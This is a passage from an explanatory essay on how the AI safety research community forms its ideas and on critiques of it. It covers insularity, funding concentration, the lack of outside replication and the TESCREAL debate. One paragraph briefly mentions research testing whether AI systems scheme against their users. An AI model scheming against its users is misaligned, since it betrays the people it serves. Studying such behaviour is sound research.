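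Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics researchers together, and the interviewees had volunteered, so the sample probably missed people with no interest in other disciplines, as well as many researchers at companies. The survey can show what keeps sympathetic researchers from doing this work, but not how many researchers are sympathetic. All the team members had themselves done research on people, so they had some stake in the answer.

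### Speed, freedom and a small circle

In a qualitative study published in 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues examined how the AI safety community forms and spreads its ideas, looking at its online forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. Princeton CITP, the university centre where they had worked together, describes how community members then carried their ideas into technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

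Ahmed and her colleagues argued that several overlapping groups had become one "epistemic community", whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge. Many came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. Others were longtermists, who give great weight to how present actions affect the distant future. The researchers imagined a computer science student who joins a club, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and follows safety research on the community's forums.

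That student never has to meet an economist or a diplomat. The study is a good account of how a community can train newcomers and still stay much the same, but Ahmed and her colleagues didn't measure how many people follow this route. They described one community in depth, so they also can't say whether it is more closed than others, such as academic economics, which has its own forums, prizes and favourite universities.

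*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a late 2025 article in Transformer, makes the sharper charge that a small circle now decides what the field studies and checks its own results. Many of its members live, work and socialise together in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Much of their funding comes from one foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. The foundation is also Transformer's main funder, as the article acknowledges.

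One example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI system. Some academics who work on language complained that newcomers from the safety community kept rediscovering existing methods. Another example is testing whether AI systems scheme against their users. In 2025 a team of researchers warned that people who run such tests might repeat the mistakes of scientists who, fifty years earlier, had read too much into the gestures of apes. A group that knew only computer science could easily have missed this lesson from the history of psychology.

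The argument for doing this research in non-profits is that universities were too slow and didn't want the work. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months "is like three years in the rest of the world". David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, said that until quite recently most academics thought the subject "very fringe". Non-profits let researchers work on it full time without waiting for their colleagues to change their minds. The complaint about slowness has some merit, since Oxford needed 308 emails to accept one small grant.

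Research freedom is easier to defend at a non-profit than at a company. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people took on. Universities have also become more welcoming. Naomi Saphra of Harvard called AI safety a "super, super hot topic", so their past rejection of the field is now a weaker reason for avoiding them.

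Researchers don't need to keep to a small circle to work quickly, either. They can put a paper online and email it to a psychologist the same day. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, a common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Researchers who talk only to their colleagues still depend on luck to bring in anyone else, as it brought Hanson to the Extropians.

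It is hard to tell whether outsiders check the field's results. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked at ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. None cited an independent replication, audit or outside attempt to break its main claim, though nine discussed their own limitations. The sample is very small, and one person coded all of it. A new paper can also hardly cite a replication of itself, because others have to read it before they can repeat the work. A better test would follow the papers for several years to see whether any outsiders tried to check their claims.

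### An inheritance from transhumanism

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who works on AI ethics, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, made a broader attack in 2024. Their paper used the acronym TESCREAL for a set of beliefs and movements that includes transhumanism, Extropianism, effective altruism and longtermism. It appeared in the same special journal issue as Ahmed's paper, and Tech Policy Press published an interview about that issue, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*.

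*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's institute, DAIR, summarises the argument that the wish to build AGI has its roots in the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement. On this account, racist, ableist and other discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among those trying to build AGI, and they use the language of safety to avoid being held responsible for present harms.

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) explains that Gebru and Torres distinguished two waves of eugenics and placed transhumanism in the second, which would improve people with technology. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres described the core of transhumanism as a plan to re-engineer humanity into a superior race of "posthumans", and called several of the other beliefs in the bundle only variations on transhumanism.

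Some of this is plainly true of the early groups' origins, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky both came out of the transhumanist movement. Bostrom's racist email of 1996 shows that at least one founder had expressed the kind of attitude that Gebru and Torres describe. It is much harder to show that such views are widespread among the people McAleese counted. Many of them joined after the Extropians had faded away, and none of the four studies of the field included questions about researchers' views on race or eugenics.

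In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan granted that the label describes something real. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, yet both assume that AI will shape the future and that minds descended from ours should spread through space. But Brennan objected that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as if they held them all. Some effective altruists, for example, worry about AI without being transhumanists.

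In *Response to recent criticisms of longtermism*, Avital Balwit, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, had already answered earlier essays by Torres, contending that Torres "misportrays longtermism". In *A harmful idea*, Torres reprinted Balwit's text with comments throughout and wrote that it got almost everything wrong. Much of this exchange was about what longtermists believe rather than whether AI is dangerous.

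An argument can have disreputable origins and still be right. Eugenics has no bearing on whether Good's intelligence explosion would happen. Brennan made a similar point about priorities, saying that people who expect AI to threaten humanity within 30 years will worry about it more than people who don't, and "The philosophy doesn't really enter into it." That goes slightly too far, because the case for making large sacrifices for a small reduction in risk still depends on how much future people matter.

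Origins matter more when a conclusion includes a value from the old movement, as Bostrom's idea of humanity's "potential" does. They also matter when outsiders have to trust a group's judgement, because people with similar hopes may overlook the same objections. Brennan thought Torres's own vision of the future was worse, but still wanted more opinions from people who had not grown up obsessed with science fiction.

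Gebru and Torres also made an argument that does not depend on history. In their abstract, they pointed out that engineers can test a system built for a particular use against a known standard. AGI has no agreed definition and no fixed use, so they argued that nobody can properly test whether it is safe, and they questioned for this reason whether anyone should build it. Navaie, who wants to improve alignment research rather than abandon it, accepted much the same point. People can put an almost unlimited range of requests to a general-purpose system, and no finite set of tests can cover them all. Navaie therefore called for better evidence from those who say their systems are safe.
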